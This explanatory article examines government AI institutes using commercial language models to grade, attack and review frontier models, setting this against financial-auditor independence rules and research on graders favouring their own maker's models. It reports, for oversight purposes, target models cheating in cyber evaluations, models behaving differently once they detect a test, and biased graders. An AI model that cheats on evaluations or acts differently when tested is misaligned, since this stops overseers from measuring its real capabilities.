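# Regulators using frontier AI models to evaluate frontier AI models

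## How governments test AI models and what they delegate to other models

An evaluation of an AI model tests what the model can do, or tends to do, under conditions the tester sets. Companies evaluate their own models, and since 2023 several governments have also run evaluations, mostly of *frontier models*, the most capable models at the time. Testers want to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether its safeguards (the measures its developer has added to prevent such help) hold up under attack, and how far the model can act without human supervision.

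Governments no longer test AI models entirely by hand. They now use commercial language models, the same sort of product as the one under test, to mark many of the answers and search the records. These models can also play the attacker or stand in for a user. They sometimes come from the company whose model the government is testing, and sometimes from a competitor.

### Who does the testing

Most of the government bodies that test frontier models, *institutes* for short, cannot compel companies to do anything. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has been building its team since November 2023. It works by agreement because it cannot impose decisions on companies, as Marta Granados Hernández notes in a 2026 commentary for CEPA, a think tank where she is a Google Public Policy Fellow. It has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, and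 OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have shared models with it before release. Voluntary testing can still change products. Granados Hernández writes that the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that none remained in the released model.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It was renamed in 2026, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its current remit under the new name, though most of its published work carries the older one. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It had completed more than 40 evaluations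 by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often provide versions with weakened or removed safeguards so that testers can see the model's underlying capabilities.

CAISI's independence is in some doubt for reasons unrelated to its tools. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. A month later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and quoted critics who feared that politics could alter or mute its findings. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models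 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only one of these bodies with legal powers of enforcement. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to general-purpose models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to a law firm's summary, WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Article 92 of the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, allows the office to evaluate a model when the documents it has gathered are not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating a risk to the Union as a whole. The office can request the source code or access through an API (a channel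 through which other software sends requests to a model), and it can fine a company that refuses.

The Commission may also appoint independent experts to test on its behalf. An implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, covers how they are selected and the technical means of access, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Article 92 sets criteria for the human experts but not for any AI model they might work with.

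The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. None of them needs an agreement or a statute to test an *open-weight model*, because the developer has published the model's parameters and anyone can download them. In 2026, CAISI downloaded and tested one such model, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

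### From a task to a score

Suppose an institute tests whether a new model can coach a beginner through a laboratory procedure that keeps failing. The new model is the *target model*, any AI model that does part of the testing is an *evaluator model*, and the company that developed a model is its *maker*. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives a sequence of steps for automated tests. UK AISI's published practice covers much of what the guide leaves out.

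The institute first writes down what it means by coaching and why testing for it is relevant to real harm. Then it looks for an existing *benchmark* (a fixed set of test questions with a way of scoring them) or writes its own. Existing benchmarks become less useful over time, because strong models can all score near the top or the questions can leak into the training data. Open-ended questions also need a *rubric*, which states what an answer must contain to earn each level of credit. An evaluator model could draft both the questions and the rubrics, but in the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, domain experts write the rubrics. UK AISI also tries to settle the method, and even draft the report, before it gets access to the target.

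The next step is *elicitation*, the search for prompts and settings that bring out what the target can do. With a poor prompt, the target may not show an ability that a determined user would find. Evaluators can try prompts by hand or have a language model do it. Either way, the Network wants the search kept separate from the final test, with two to five questions for a first look, roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the items for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent held back for the final run.

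Testing also requires code that sends each question to the target, supplies any tools and logs the result. UK AISI offers a free framework for this, called Inspect. Models can write such code too, and the institutes already use them for related engineering work. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a July 2026 exercise in which the institute's engineers used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in its research platform.

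Some tests ask the target model a single question, but a test of how it coaches a beginner needs a user who replies and makes a beginner's mistakes. An evaluator model can play that user. It can also return invented results when the target calls a tool such as a search engine, or play an attacker, writing prompts and staging situations to draw out behaviour that the target's developer has tried to prevent. A model that plays the attacker is called a *red-teaming model*. UK AISI uses one in its tests of whether models would sabotage safety research.

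A *grader* then scores each answer against the rubric. When the grader is a large language model (LLM), evaluators also call it an LLM judge or an autograder. Before it reports the result as a number with a margin of error, the institute checks the *transcripts*, the full records of the target's inputs, its outputs and what its tools returned. It looks for scores that are misleading, perhaps because the target misread an instruction, refused to answer, or found a solution file left in the test environment. A large test produces more text than people can read, so an evaluator model called a *transcript reviewer* can help them by searching for specified behaviour.

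An evaluator model can bend that number from any of these positions, though by different routes.

| Job | What the evaluator model produces | How a fault reaches the score |
|---|---|---|
| Writing test items | Questions, scenarios, rubrics | The items miss the ability in question, or suit some models better than others |
| Tuning prompts | Instructions for the target | Weak prompts understate what the target can do |
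| Writing code | Test software, scoring scripts | A bug marks right answers wrong, or the reverse |
| Playing the attacker | Prompts meant to defeat safeguards | A feeble attacker makes the safeguards look strong |
| Simulating users and tools | Replies, tool results | An implausible reply reveals that the situation is a test, and the target behaves differently |
| Grading | A score for each answer | Leniency or harshness goes straight into the result |
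| Reviewing transcripts | Flags on suspect passages | Cheating that it misses stays in the count as success |

### Scores from a program and scores from a judge

Many cyber tests don't need a model to grade them. UK AISI makes heavy use of capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model being tested has to find a "flag" hidden in a computer system, and a short program can check whether it found the right one. Programming tasks can be scored with unit tests, which run a piece of code and check what it does, and multiple-choice questions can be scored by comparing letters. Anyone with the answers and the program can repeat the scoring and get the same mark, regardless of who made the models involved.

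The laboratory coaching test is harder to score because two good answers may share hardly a sentence, and a dangerous answer may differ from a useless one in a single step. The institute could recast the test as multiple choice, but UK AISI holds that open-ended questions give a much more complete picture of a model's capabilities. The Network also warns that a decision to automate can push evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine scores easily instead of what they set out to measure. Evaluators therefore still need tests that a grader judges, and the score in those tests is the grader's output. If the grader scores a certain style of answer too highly, the published figure will include that bias, and averaging over more questions will not remove it, so the independence of the evaluator model matters most in these tests.

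Evaluator models still have some influence on the result when a program keeps the score. The program can confirm that the target model obtained the flag, but not that it did so without cheating. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability, an area where flags are common. Someone then has to judge which successes to exclude, and in a large test a model reviewing the transcripts may make the initial selection. If an evaluator model also handled elicitation and tuned the prompts badly, the program will record a score that is too low.

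### Why institutes delegate

The Network defines automated evaluations as those "where model responses are graded automatically, often by an LLM", and calls them increasingly central to how organisations measure AI capabilities. It treats the practice as ordinary, which is understandable given how long human grading takes. A modest test of 300 open-ended questions, with ten attempts at each to show how much the answers vary and three settings of the target model, produces 9,000 answers. An expert who spent five minutes on each would need 750 hours, or more than four months of full-time work.

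Institutes have less than four months to test a model. UK AISI's 2024 account describes tiers of testing. The lightest is fully automated and takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If it finds something worrying, a second tier adds another week or two of manual work, and full expert red teaming can take several weeks more. When Anthropic gave UK AISI access to Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release, the institute published its evaluation within a week, according to Granados Hernández. Experts are expensive and slow, so UK AISI's red teams cover fewer areas than the automated tests and usually try each scenario only once.

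NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from January 2026, says automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective and recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. Several institutes fit that description. CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The European Commission has recruited a Scientific Panel of 60 outside experts to advise the AI Office, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

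Besides saving money and time, a fixed grader applies one rubric in much the same way to every model, which a changing team of tired experts may not do. The Network asks evaluators to keep the grader the same whenever they compare models. The advice is sensible, but an institute that compares several makers' products with one commercial grader may well be using a model that belongs to the same *model family* as one of those products and competes with the rest. A model family is a group of models from one maker that share data, methods or ancestry.

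### A helper whose maker has a stake

In 2024, UK AISI argued for third-party evaluations on the grounds that they will often have "legitimacy through their independence and absence of conflicts of interest". When the evaluator is a commercial model, a company with an interest in the result is again involved in the evaluation.

If the tested company made the grader, the grader may score the company's model too generously. This bias may be unintentional, since two models with similar training may favor the same kinds of answers or have the same blind spots. The company may also run the grader's servers, which gives it some control over how its product is measured. A grader from a rival company doesn't share a developer with the tested model, but the rival benefits if that model scores badly. Using the rival's grader may also require sending the rival an unreleased model's answers.

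The maker's influence on a well-run test could be too small to matter, because government experts write the rubric, the grader only applies it, and the Network tells evaluators to check a sample of the grades against human judgement. But an institute cannot confirm this by inspecting a closed commercial model, since the maker does not release its parameters. The institute has to measure the grader's errors or use an evaluator model that it can run on its own machines, if one is good enough for the job.

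## What independence requires: the rules for financial auditors

Financial auditors have long had conflicts of interest like these. A company that sells shares to the public must pay an outside accounting firm to check its accounts. Investors still rely on the result, so regulators have had to decide which ties between an auditor and its client are acceptable. They have also had to decide what an auditor may buy from a company it audits. An institute is in a similar position when it uses a company's older model to grade that company's new one.

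The rules for financial auditors are the most developed attempt to spell out what independence consists of, though they do not bind government institutes. In at least one case, a judge had to apply them to an auditor that had built a product on its client's software.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, sets its independence requirements for auditors in Rule 2-01 of Regulation S-X. Under the general standard in the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, an auditor is not independent if they are incapable of objective and impartial judgement, or if "a reasonable investor with knowledge of all relevant facts and circumstances" would conclude that they are incapable of it. Auditors call the two requirements independence in fact and independence in appearance.

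The SEC cares about the appearance of independence partly because independence in fact is a state of mind, which outsiders can't inspect. An audit is also of little use if investors don't believe it. An auditor accused of a conflict therefore can't answer by showing that the audit was sound.

When the detailed rules don't cover a relationship, the SEC first considers whether the relationship gives the auditor and client a shared or conflicting interest, has auditors checking their own work, makes them act as the client's managers or employees, or makes them the client's advocates. The detailed rules can be very strict. For example, an auditor on the engagement who carries a consumer loan balance of more than $10,000 with a bank client breaks the rules, whether or not anyone thinks the debt would sway the audit.

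The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, which writes a worldwide code of ethics for the profession, takes a looser approach. Its code sorts threats to an accountant's independence into five categories (IESBA, 2025). *Self-interest* is a financial or other interest that could sway the accountant's judgement. *Self-review* is having to rely on earlier work by oneself or one's colleagues, which the accountant may not evaluate properly. *Advocacy* is promoting a client's position so far that objectivity suffers. *Familiarity* is a long or close relationship that leaves the accountant too sympathetic to the client or too accepting of its work. *Intimidation* is real or perceived pressure that deters the accountant from acting objectively.

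An accountant who finds such a threat must ask whether a reasonable and informed third party would consider it acceptable. If not, the accountant must remove the circumstance that causes it, apply safeguards that reduce it to an acceptable level, or give up the work. Safeguards cannot reduce some threats enough, which leaves only the other two options.

Under the SEC's test, an institute choosing an evaluator model would have to ask whether an informed outsider would trust an OpenAI model to grade OpenAI's own models. IESBA's method leaves more room for measurement. If the institute knows how often the grader errs, and in whose favour, it may be able to argue that the threat to independence is acceptably small. The SEC's test is harder to satisfy with data, because an evaluator can fail it by appearing biased even if its grading is accurate.

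IESBA's account of objectivity also includes freedom from undue reliance on technology, as well as on individuals and organisations. IESBA warns of automation bias, a tendency to favour an automated system's output even when human reasoning or contrary information gives grounds for doubt. An institute with 9,000 neatly formatted scores and a week to publish is clearly at risk of this bias.

### What Congress changed after Enron

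In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after it emerged that the company had kept large debts off its books. In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and business.

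Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002. The Act ended the profession's self-regulation for audits of public companies and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and writes the standards they follow. A committee of directors independent of management must now hire, pay and oversee the auditor, and the partner who leads an audit must be replaced after five years. A member of the audit team who wants a job overseeing financial reporting at the client must wait a year. Rule 2-01 currently exempts most people who worked on the audit for ten hours or fewer from this wait.

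The Act also bars auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit. The SEC had already restricted many of these services in 2000. They include bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems, valuations, actuarial work and outsourced internal audit. Rule 2-01 makes an exception for these five when it is reasonable to conclude that the results won't be audited, which shows that the concern is self-review, since a firm is badly placed to look for errors in books it kept itself.

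Sarbanes-Oxley did not change the basic arrangement in which a company pays its own auditor. Its list of banned services covers what auditors provide to their clients, whereas with an evaluator model, the tested company provides something to the tester. The part of Rule 2-01 relevant to that direction is a short paragraph on business relationships.

### What an auditor may buy from its client

Rule 2-01 bars an audit firm from any direct business relationship with a company it audits, and from any indirect one that is material, meaning large enough to matter. It makes an exception for a firm that is "a consumer in the ordinary course of business".

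A witness in the proceedings that led to the SEC's *In the Matter of Ernst & Young LLP* (2004) recalled that, under the rule as first written, the auditor of the grocery chain A&P could not have bought a loaf of bread there. The SEC therefore made an exception for goods and services that auditors buy from clients for their own use. In 2000 it said that the product should be routine and that the auditor should buy it on the terms available to the client's other customers. An auditor that resells the client's product is not a consumer, and a purchase that is significant to the audit firm or its employees is not in the ordinary course of business.

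An older example in the SEC's guidance is closer to the use of evaluator models than the bread example is. An accounting firm prepared tax returns for its customers and had a computer company, which it also audited, process the data. The SEC accepted this as ordinary consumption, on condition that the billings were not significant to the firm, to the local office that did the audit, or to the computer company. So an auditor may use a client's machines in its own professional work. But the firm in the example was preparing other people's tax returns. The example would match an institute that grades a company's model with that company's own product only if the firm had used the computer company's program to check that company's books.

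### Ernst & Young and PeopleSoft

Ernst & Young (EY) audited PeopleSoft for the fiscal years 1994 to 1999. PeopleSoft made software that large organisations used to run their payroll, personnel records and finances, and its revenue grew from about $113 million in 1995 to $1.4 billion in 1999. In 1996 PeopleSoft described its relationship with EY as having four dimensions. EY was PeopleSoft's auditor and earned almost $1.7 million from the audits over the six years. EY was also a customer, running its own payroll and finances on PeopleSoft's software. EY's tax group sold a product built with PeopleSoft's tools. EY's consultants installed PeopleSoft's software for other organisations, work that brought in about $425 million between fiscal 1995 and 1999. The SEC's staff objected to the tax group's product and to the consultants' conduct.

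The product was a version of GEMS, EY's program for handling the taxes and pay of employees posted abroad. A licence that took effect in October 1994 let EY rebuild GEMS with PeopleSoft's development tools so that it ran inside PeopleSoft's personnel system. EY agreed to pay PeopleSoft 15 per cent of each licence fee it received and 30 per cent of each renewal, with a minimum of $300,000 in royalties, and it paid another $75,000 for technical support. PeopleSoft had a say in the product's price and quality and could approve the marketing. EY could not distribute the product to PeopleSoft's direct competitors. In one brochure, which carried both companies' logos, EY promised customers a "win-win equation".

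EY licensed only three copies of GEMS and earned $767,500 in fees from them, while the firm's total revenues in 1999 were $6.1 billion. But Brenda Murray, the SEC's chief administrative law judge, gave no weight to the size of the deal. The SEC had refused in 1989 to apply a materiality threshold to joint ventures between auditors and clients, because the conflict comes more from the closeness of the venture than from the revenue. Higher sales of GEMS meant higher royalties for PeopleSoft, so auditor and client both wanted it to succeed. Murray found that this made GEMS a joint product and the arrangement a direct business relationship.

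EY's main defence was that it had licensed a software tool as any consumer might. Murray disagreed because a consumer uses a product up, whereas EY had passed PeopleSoft's tools on to its own customers inside a new program. The deal was also unusual, as EY's senior expert on independence, Edmund Coulson, knew of no other case in which EY had paid a royalty to a company it audited. EY compared itself to the accounting firm in the tax-return example, but Murray answered that using a client's computers to run calculations differs in character from licensing a client's proprietary code and turning it into a unique joint product.

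Murray treated the consulting work differently, and this part of her decision is probably more useful to an institute. The agreement that let EY install PeopleSoft's software fell under the exception, because EY's consultants could not have done their normal work without it. But the two companies' conduct under the agreement broke the rule, because they exchanged confidential customer information and planned their sales together. In January 1999 a PeopleSoft manager told thirteen salespeople that EY had to help close seven to ten health-care deals in the next 45 days, and urged them to let EY into their sales efforts. EY earned $372,000 from auditing PeopleSoft in 1998 and $150 million from installing its software. She concluded that no reasonable investor who knew all this would have thought the auditor objective.

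EY argued that other software consultants did the same, and one of its experts testified that nobody with a modest understanding of the software business would have mistaken the arrangement for a partnership. Murray replied that industry custom was no excuse for an auditor, and that the reasonable investor is not a member of a specialised group. EY also pointed out that no investor or analyst had complained, but Murray noted that most of the evidence was in internal emails and documents that no outsider had seen. An institute would be in a similar position if it argued that everyone in AI grades with commercial models and that nobody has objected, especially if it had not named its grader.

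The decision describes weak internal checks at EY. Coulson approved the licence without reading it, after two or three phone calls of about twenty minutes each, and relied on what the partner who had started the project told him. The partner in charge of the audit certified EY's independence year after year and learned of the licence only in April 1999. EY had a two-page list, never formally adopted, of things its staff could not do with audit clients, such as joint sales calls and joint marketing. PeopleSoft copied very similar warnings into its own file on EY, under the heading "Red Flags", and the two companies then did much of what the list ruled out.

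Murray ordered EY to stop violating the rules, give up the $1,686,500 in audit fees with interest, and hire an independent consultant to review its practices. She also barred it from taking on new SEC-registered audit clients for six months. The case did not depend on any error in PeopleSoft's accounts. Both sides asked for a quick end, and ten days later the SEC's *Order Granting Motion for Expedited Entry of Final Order* (2004) made the decision final. EY called the sanctions harsh but accepted them, according to Carlino's *E&Y won't challenge client ban*.

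### Using a client's software today

EY's use of PeopleSoft for its own payroll was never in dispute, and audit firms still rely on the distinction between buying a client's products and going into business with the client. A large firm can hardly avoid buying software from companies it audits. Deloitte, for example, has long audited Microsoft. Under Rule 2-01, it can license Microsoft's office programs for its staff on ordinary terms, but it can't share revenue with Microsoft on a joint product or send consultants to sell alongside Microsoft's salespeople. Because EY does not audit Microsoft, it can advertise a formal alliance with the company.

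An institute that buys access to a commercial model at the published price, on the same terms as any other customer, looks like an ordinary consumer. It looks less like one if the maker supplies free credits, lends engineers to tune the grader, or announces the project jointly. Using one of the versions with weakened safeguards as a red-teaming model would be hard to call routine, because other customers can't get those versions. If an institute and a company built a grader together and the company then advertised it, the arrangement would be close to GEMS.

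Another condition is that a purchase should not be significant to the buyer. An institute's spending on model access is probably trivial to the model's maker and may be modest for the institute. But an institute that could not finish its tests without a particular model depends on its supplier much more than a firm depends on the supplier of its word processor.

The consumer exception covers the commercial terms of a purchase, so meeting it doesn't solve the larger problem of bias in the grader. The exception works for auditors because payroll software has no bearing on whether its maker's accounts are accurate, and a spreadsheet adds up a column the same way whoever owns the spreadsheet company. An institute buys a grader for something much closer to judgement, and could pay full price, on standard terms, for one that systematically favours its maker's products. Auditing has a separate standard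 for judgement that an auditor buys from others.

### Specialists whom the auditor brings in

Auditors often need expertise they don't have, so they may hire an actuary to assess a pension liability or a geologist to assess an oil reserve. The PCAOB's standard AS 1210, *Using the Work of an Auditor-Engaged Specialist*, covers these outside experts. The auditor has to assess the specialist's knowledge, skill and ability, and whether the specialist is objective enough for the job. The specialist doesn't have to meet the full independence rules that apply to the audit firm.

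Objectivity here means the ability to exercise impartial judgement on the issues the specialist's work covers. The auditor has to check both the specialist and the specialist's employer for relationships with the audited company, such as employment, ownership, contracts or family ties. If a relationship affects the specialist's objectivity, the auditor must either do additional work on the data, significant assumptions and methods behind the specialist's conclusions or engage another specialist.

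AS 1210 fits evaluator models better than the consumer exception does. The grader stands in for the specialist and its maker for the specialist's employer, so a grader made by the tested company has an obvious tie to that company. AS 1210 would not forbid using such a grader outright, but it would require the institute to examine the grader's work more closely or find another grader. The institute would also need evidence that the grader was competent at the task, which a general reputation as a strong model does not provide.

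The additional work is harder for an institute than for an auditor. An auditor can ask a valuer which discount rate she used and why, and then test a different one. An institute can't examine the workings of a closed model in this way. It can ask the grader to explain each score, but the explanation is more output from the same model and may not describe how the model arrived at the score. The institute must therefore test the grader from the outside. It can have the grader score the same work a thousand times with small changes to the inputs, which no actuary would do when valuing a pension fund, and compare the grader's answers with those of human experts.

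### Do such rules change what auditors report?

The best evidence that independence rules change audit results comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly report by an outside environmental auditor. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee, as companies do in finance. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year randomised trial they ran with the state's pollution regulator on 473 plants.

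About half of the plants stayed under the existing system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A separate technical team repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants soon after the auditors' visits. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the team's.

Under the existing system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the standard for particulate matter, when the true share was 59 per cent. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants then reduced their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they no longer expected a falsely favourable report.

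The trial changed the choice of auditor, the source of the fee and the checking at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Institutes already have some of what the treatment introduced, since they choose their own evaluator models and the tested company doesn't pay for the evaluation. The repeat measurements seem the most transferable part. In Gujarat they caught false readings and gave auditors who knew about them a reason to be honest. A random check gives a model no such reason, so re-marking a sample of a grader's work by hand can only reveal the errors, and the institute then has to correct for them.

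Research is less clear on whether audit firms go easier on companies that also buy consulting services from them. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, found that companies buying more of these services from their auditors were more likely to report profits that just met or narrowly beat forecasts. These companies also made larger discretionary accruals, which are accounting estimates that managers can use to shift profit between years. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, adjusted for the companies' performance and found that the link with accruals largely disappeared.

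Other researchers looked at more direct signs of a lenient audit. Auditors must warn investors when a company may not survive the year, and they can lose the client by doing so. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant relation between fees for non-audit services and the auditor's willingness to issue this warning. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) studied companies that had to correct their published accounts. Fees for designing financial systems, one of the services that Congress banned, were not consistently linked to corrections. Companies that bought tax services from their auditor had fewer corrections.

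The fee studies are observational, and companies that buy a lot of consulting differ from others in many ways, so the Gujarat trial deserves more weight on whether incentives can corrupt an audit. Still, a tie that looks bad may have little effect on the result, so the effect has to be measured case by case, which is at least feasible for a grader.

### What the rules for AI evaluators cover

The rules for AI evaluators are much less detailed. In the EU, experts whom the Commission may appoint under Article 92 of the AI Act must meet the criteria in Article 68, which require expertise in AI, independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. This is a strict standard for people because it rules out ties to any provider, not only the one under investigation. But an expert with no such ties could apparently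 grade every answer with the investigated company's own model and still meet the criteria. It seems reasonable to argue that an expert who relied on a biased grader would not be working objectively, but that argument depends heavily on the word "objectively".

Companies can follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to having qualified independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, unless a model is similarly safe to one already assessed or no suitable evaluator can be found. The Code describes a qualified evaluator in terms of domain expertise, technical skill and information security. These criteria concern the evaluator's staff and organisation, and would be hard to apply to where a grader comes from.

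The most ambitious proposal is in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which calls for private auditors to verify leading AI companies' safety and security claims using confidential information. It borrows openly from finance, including a PCAOB-style "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. To protect independence, it recommends mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. It also recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry in either direction, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

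Brundage and colleagues also want audit procedures automated wherever feasible, and they suggest AI-powered summaries for information too sensitive to share directly with the auditor. Both proposals would increase the use of evaluator models. The safeguards they list apply to firms, contracts and careers, so an auditor could satisfy all of them even if a model from the company being tested wrote the summaries. The disclosure rule is the easiest to extend. If "financial relationships" included purchases of model access, an auditor would have to name its supplier, and readers would at least know about the tie.

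### Where the comparison breaks down

Many of the rules that keep financial auditors independent would not work on an AI model. Rotation, cooling-off periods and suspensions are designed for auditors who might be tempted and can be deterred. A model has no fee, partner's bonus or professional licence to lose, and no hope of a job at the client.

The grader's maker has all of these interests. It also chooses the training data, decides which answers to reward, and can change a hosted model after the institute has started to use it. Financial auditors come under pressure during the engagement or while they hope for the next one, whereas a grader may have been influenced before the institute writes its first question. Even if nobody intended this influence, it creates something like a familiarity threat.

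An institute also has fewer alternatives than a company whose auditor has a conflict of interest. The company can usually hire another large firm with no stake in the matter. An institute that wants a grader near the frontier has to use a model from the company it is testing or from one of that company's competitors, unless it accepts an open-weight model or develops its own evaluator.

The institute has one advantage over the SEC, which relies on appearances because it can't look into an auditor's mind. The institute can't look into a closed model either, but it can have the model grade answers of known quality from several makers' models, with the names removed, and check which maker's answers it favours. This test won't settle whether the public trusts the arrangement, but it makes much of independence in fact an empirical question. Researchers have begun to measure how much graders favour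 answers from models of their own kind.

The table applies IESBA's categories to the ties an institute may have through its evaluator model. IESBA lists the last tie as a bias rather than one of the five threats.

| Tie | Threat | What could go wrong | Closest auditing rule or case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute buys access from the tested company at the public price | Little self-interest; the model's judgement still needs checking | The purchase is clean but the grader is biased | Consumer exception in Rule 2-01 |
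| The tested company gives free credits or builds the grader jointly with the institute | Self-interest | The institute has a stake in the company's goodwill or in the joint product | The PeopleSoft licence |
| The grader belongs to the target's model family | Self-review, familiarity | The grader overrates answers like its own or misses errors it shares with the target | Ban on auditing one's own work; AS 1210 |
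| The grader comes from a rival of the tested company | Self-interest | The rival gains if the target scores badly | Conflicting interests under Rule 2-01; AS 1210 by analogy |
| The maker has trained the model to present the maker favourably | Advocacy | The grader excuses failures or plays down risks | Ban on acting as the client's advocate |
| The tested company can withdraw the evaluator model or early access to new models | Intimidation | The institute softens a finding to keep its access | IESBA's duty to remove the threat, reduce it or give up the work |
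| Staff move between the institute and the maker | Familiarity, self-interest | Staff trust a former employer's model too readily, or hope for a job there | One-year wait in Rule 2-01 |
| Staff accept the grader's scores without checking them | Automation bias | Errors from any of the other ties reach the published result | IESBA's warning on undue reliance on technology |

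## Do graders favour models from their own maker?

Some graders favour models from their own maker, but the effect is smaller and less consistent than early studies suggested. A grader has a *self-preference* if it scores its own outputs higher than their quality warrants, and a *family preference* if it does the same for other models from its maker. Family preference is the main concern when an institute grades a company's unreleased model with one the company already sells, but most experiments have measured self-preference.

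### Early experiments

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared the verdicts of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 with those of people. GPT-4 picked the same winner as people more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. It also gave its own answers a win rate 10 per cent higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave its own a win rate 25 per cent higher. But both graders also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers concluded that they had too little data to say the graders were biased towards their own answers.

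A year later, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reported something closer to a preference for models from the grader's own maker. When OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo was the grader, GPT models ranked slightly higher than people had ranked them, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, investigated why models favour their own output. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then asked each model to choose between its own summary and one by another model or a person. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5 per cent accuracy. The team then gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 extra training that changed how well they recognised their own work, and the models that recognised it better also preferred it more strongly. The researchers suspected that recognition causes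 the preference, but acknowledged that a correlation could not prove it.

Part of the evidence for self-preference came from two models that judged the same pairs of summaries. The rates at which they preferred their own summaries added up to more than 100 per cent. Two fair graders would not produce that total, so at least one of the models was biased, though the total does not show which.

### What two graders cannot settle

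Suppose companies A and B each make a model, and each model grades both models' answers to the same test.

| | Model A's score | Model B's score | Model A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Grader B | 74 | 76 | −2 |

Grader A puts model A ahead by 10 points, and grader B puts model B ahead by 2. These leads are in opposite directions, so they differ by 12 points, a difference statisticians call the *interaction* between grader and model. Both graders give an average score of 75, so neither is stricter overall. These results don't establish that each grader adds 6 points for its own maker's model.

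But the 12-point gap could come from either grader or both. Let *g* be model A's true lead in points. Grader A then overstates its own model's position by 10 − *g*, and grader B overstates its own model's position by 2 + *g*. These add up to 12 whatever *g* is. Grader B has all of the bias if model A is really 10 points better, and grader A has all of it if model B is really 2 points better. If model A's true lead is 15, grader A understates its own model's position by 5 points and grader B overstates its own model's by 17.

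More test questions would measure the 12 points more precisely, but they wouldn't show how many of those points come from favouritism. For that, an institute needs independent knowledge of what scores the answers deserve, which researchers call *ground truth*. Grader A could realistically be right, because institutes want strong models as graders, and a strong model may rate its own answers highly because they are good.

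### Comparing graders with people

The most direct source of ground truth is a set of scores from people, often called gold labels. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected answers to 596 prompts from nine models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. Three trained annotators scored every answer on qualities such as completeness and faithfulness to the source. The same nine models then graded all the answers, and the researchers fitted a regression that, simplified, looks like this:

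*grader's score = grader's leniency + sensitivity × human score + own-model bonus + family bonus + error*

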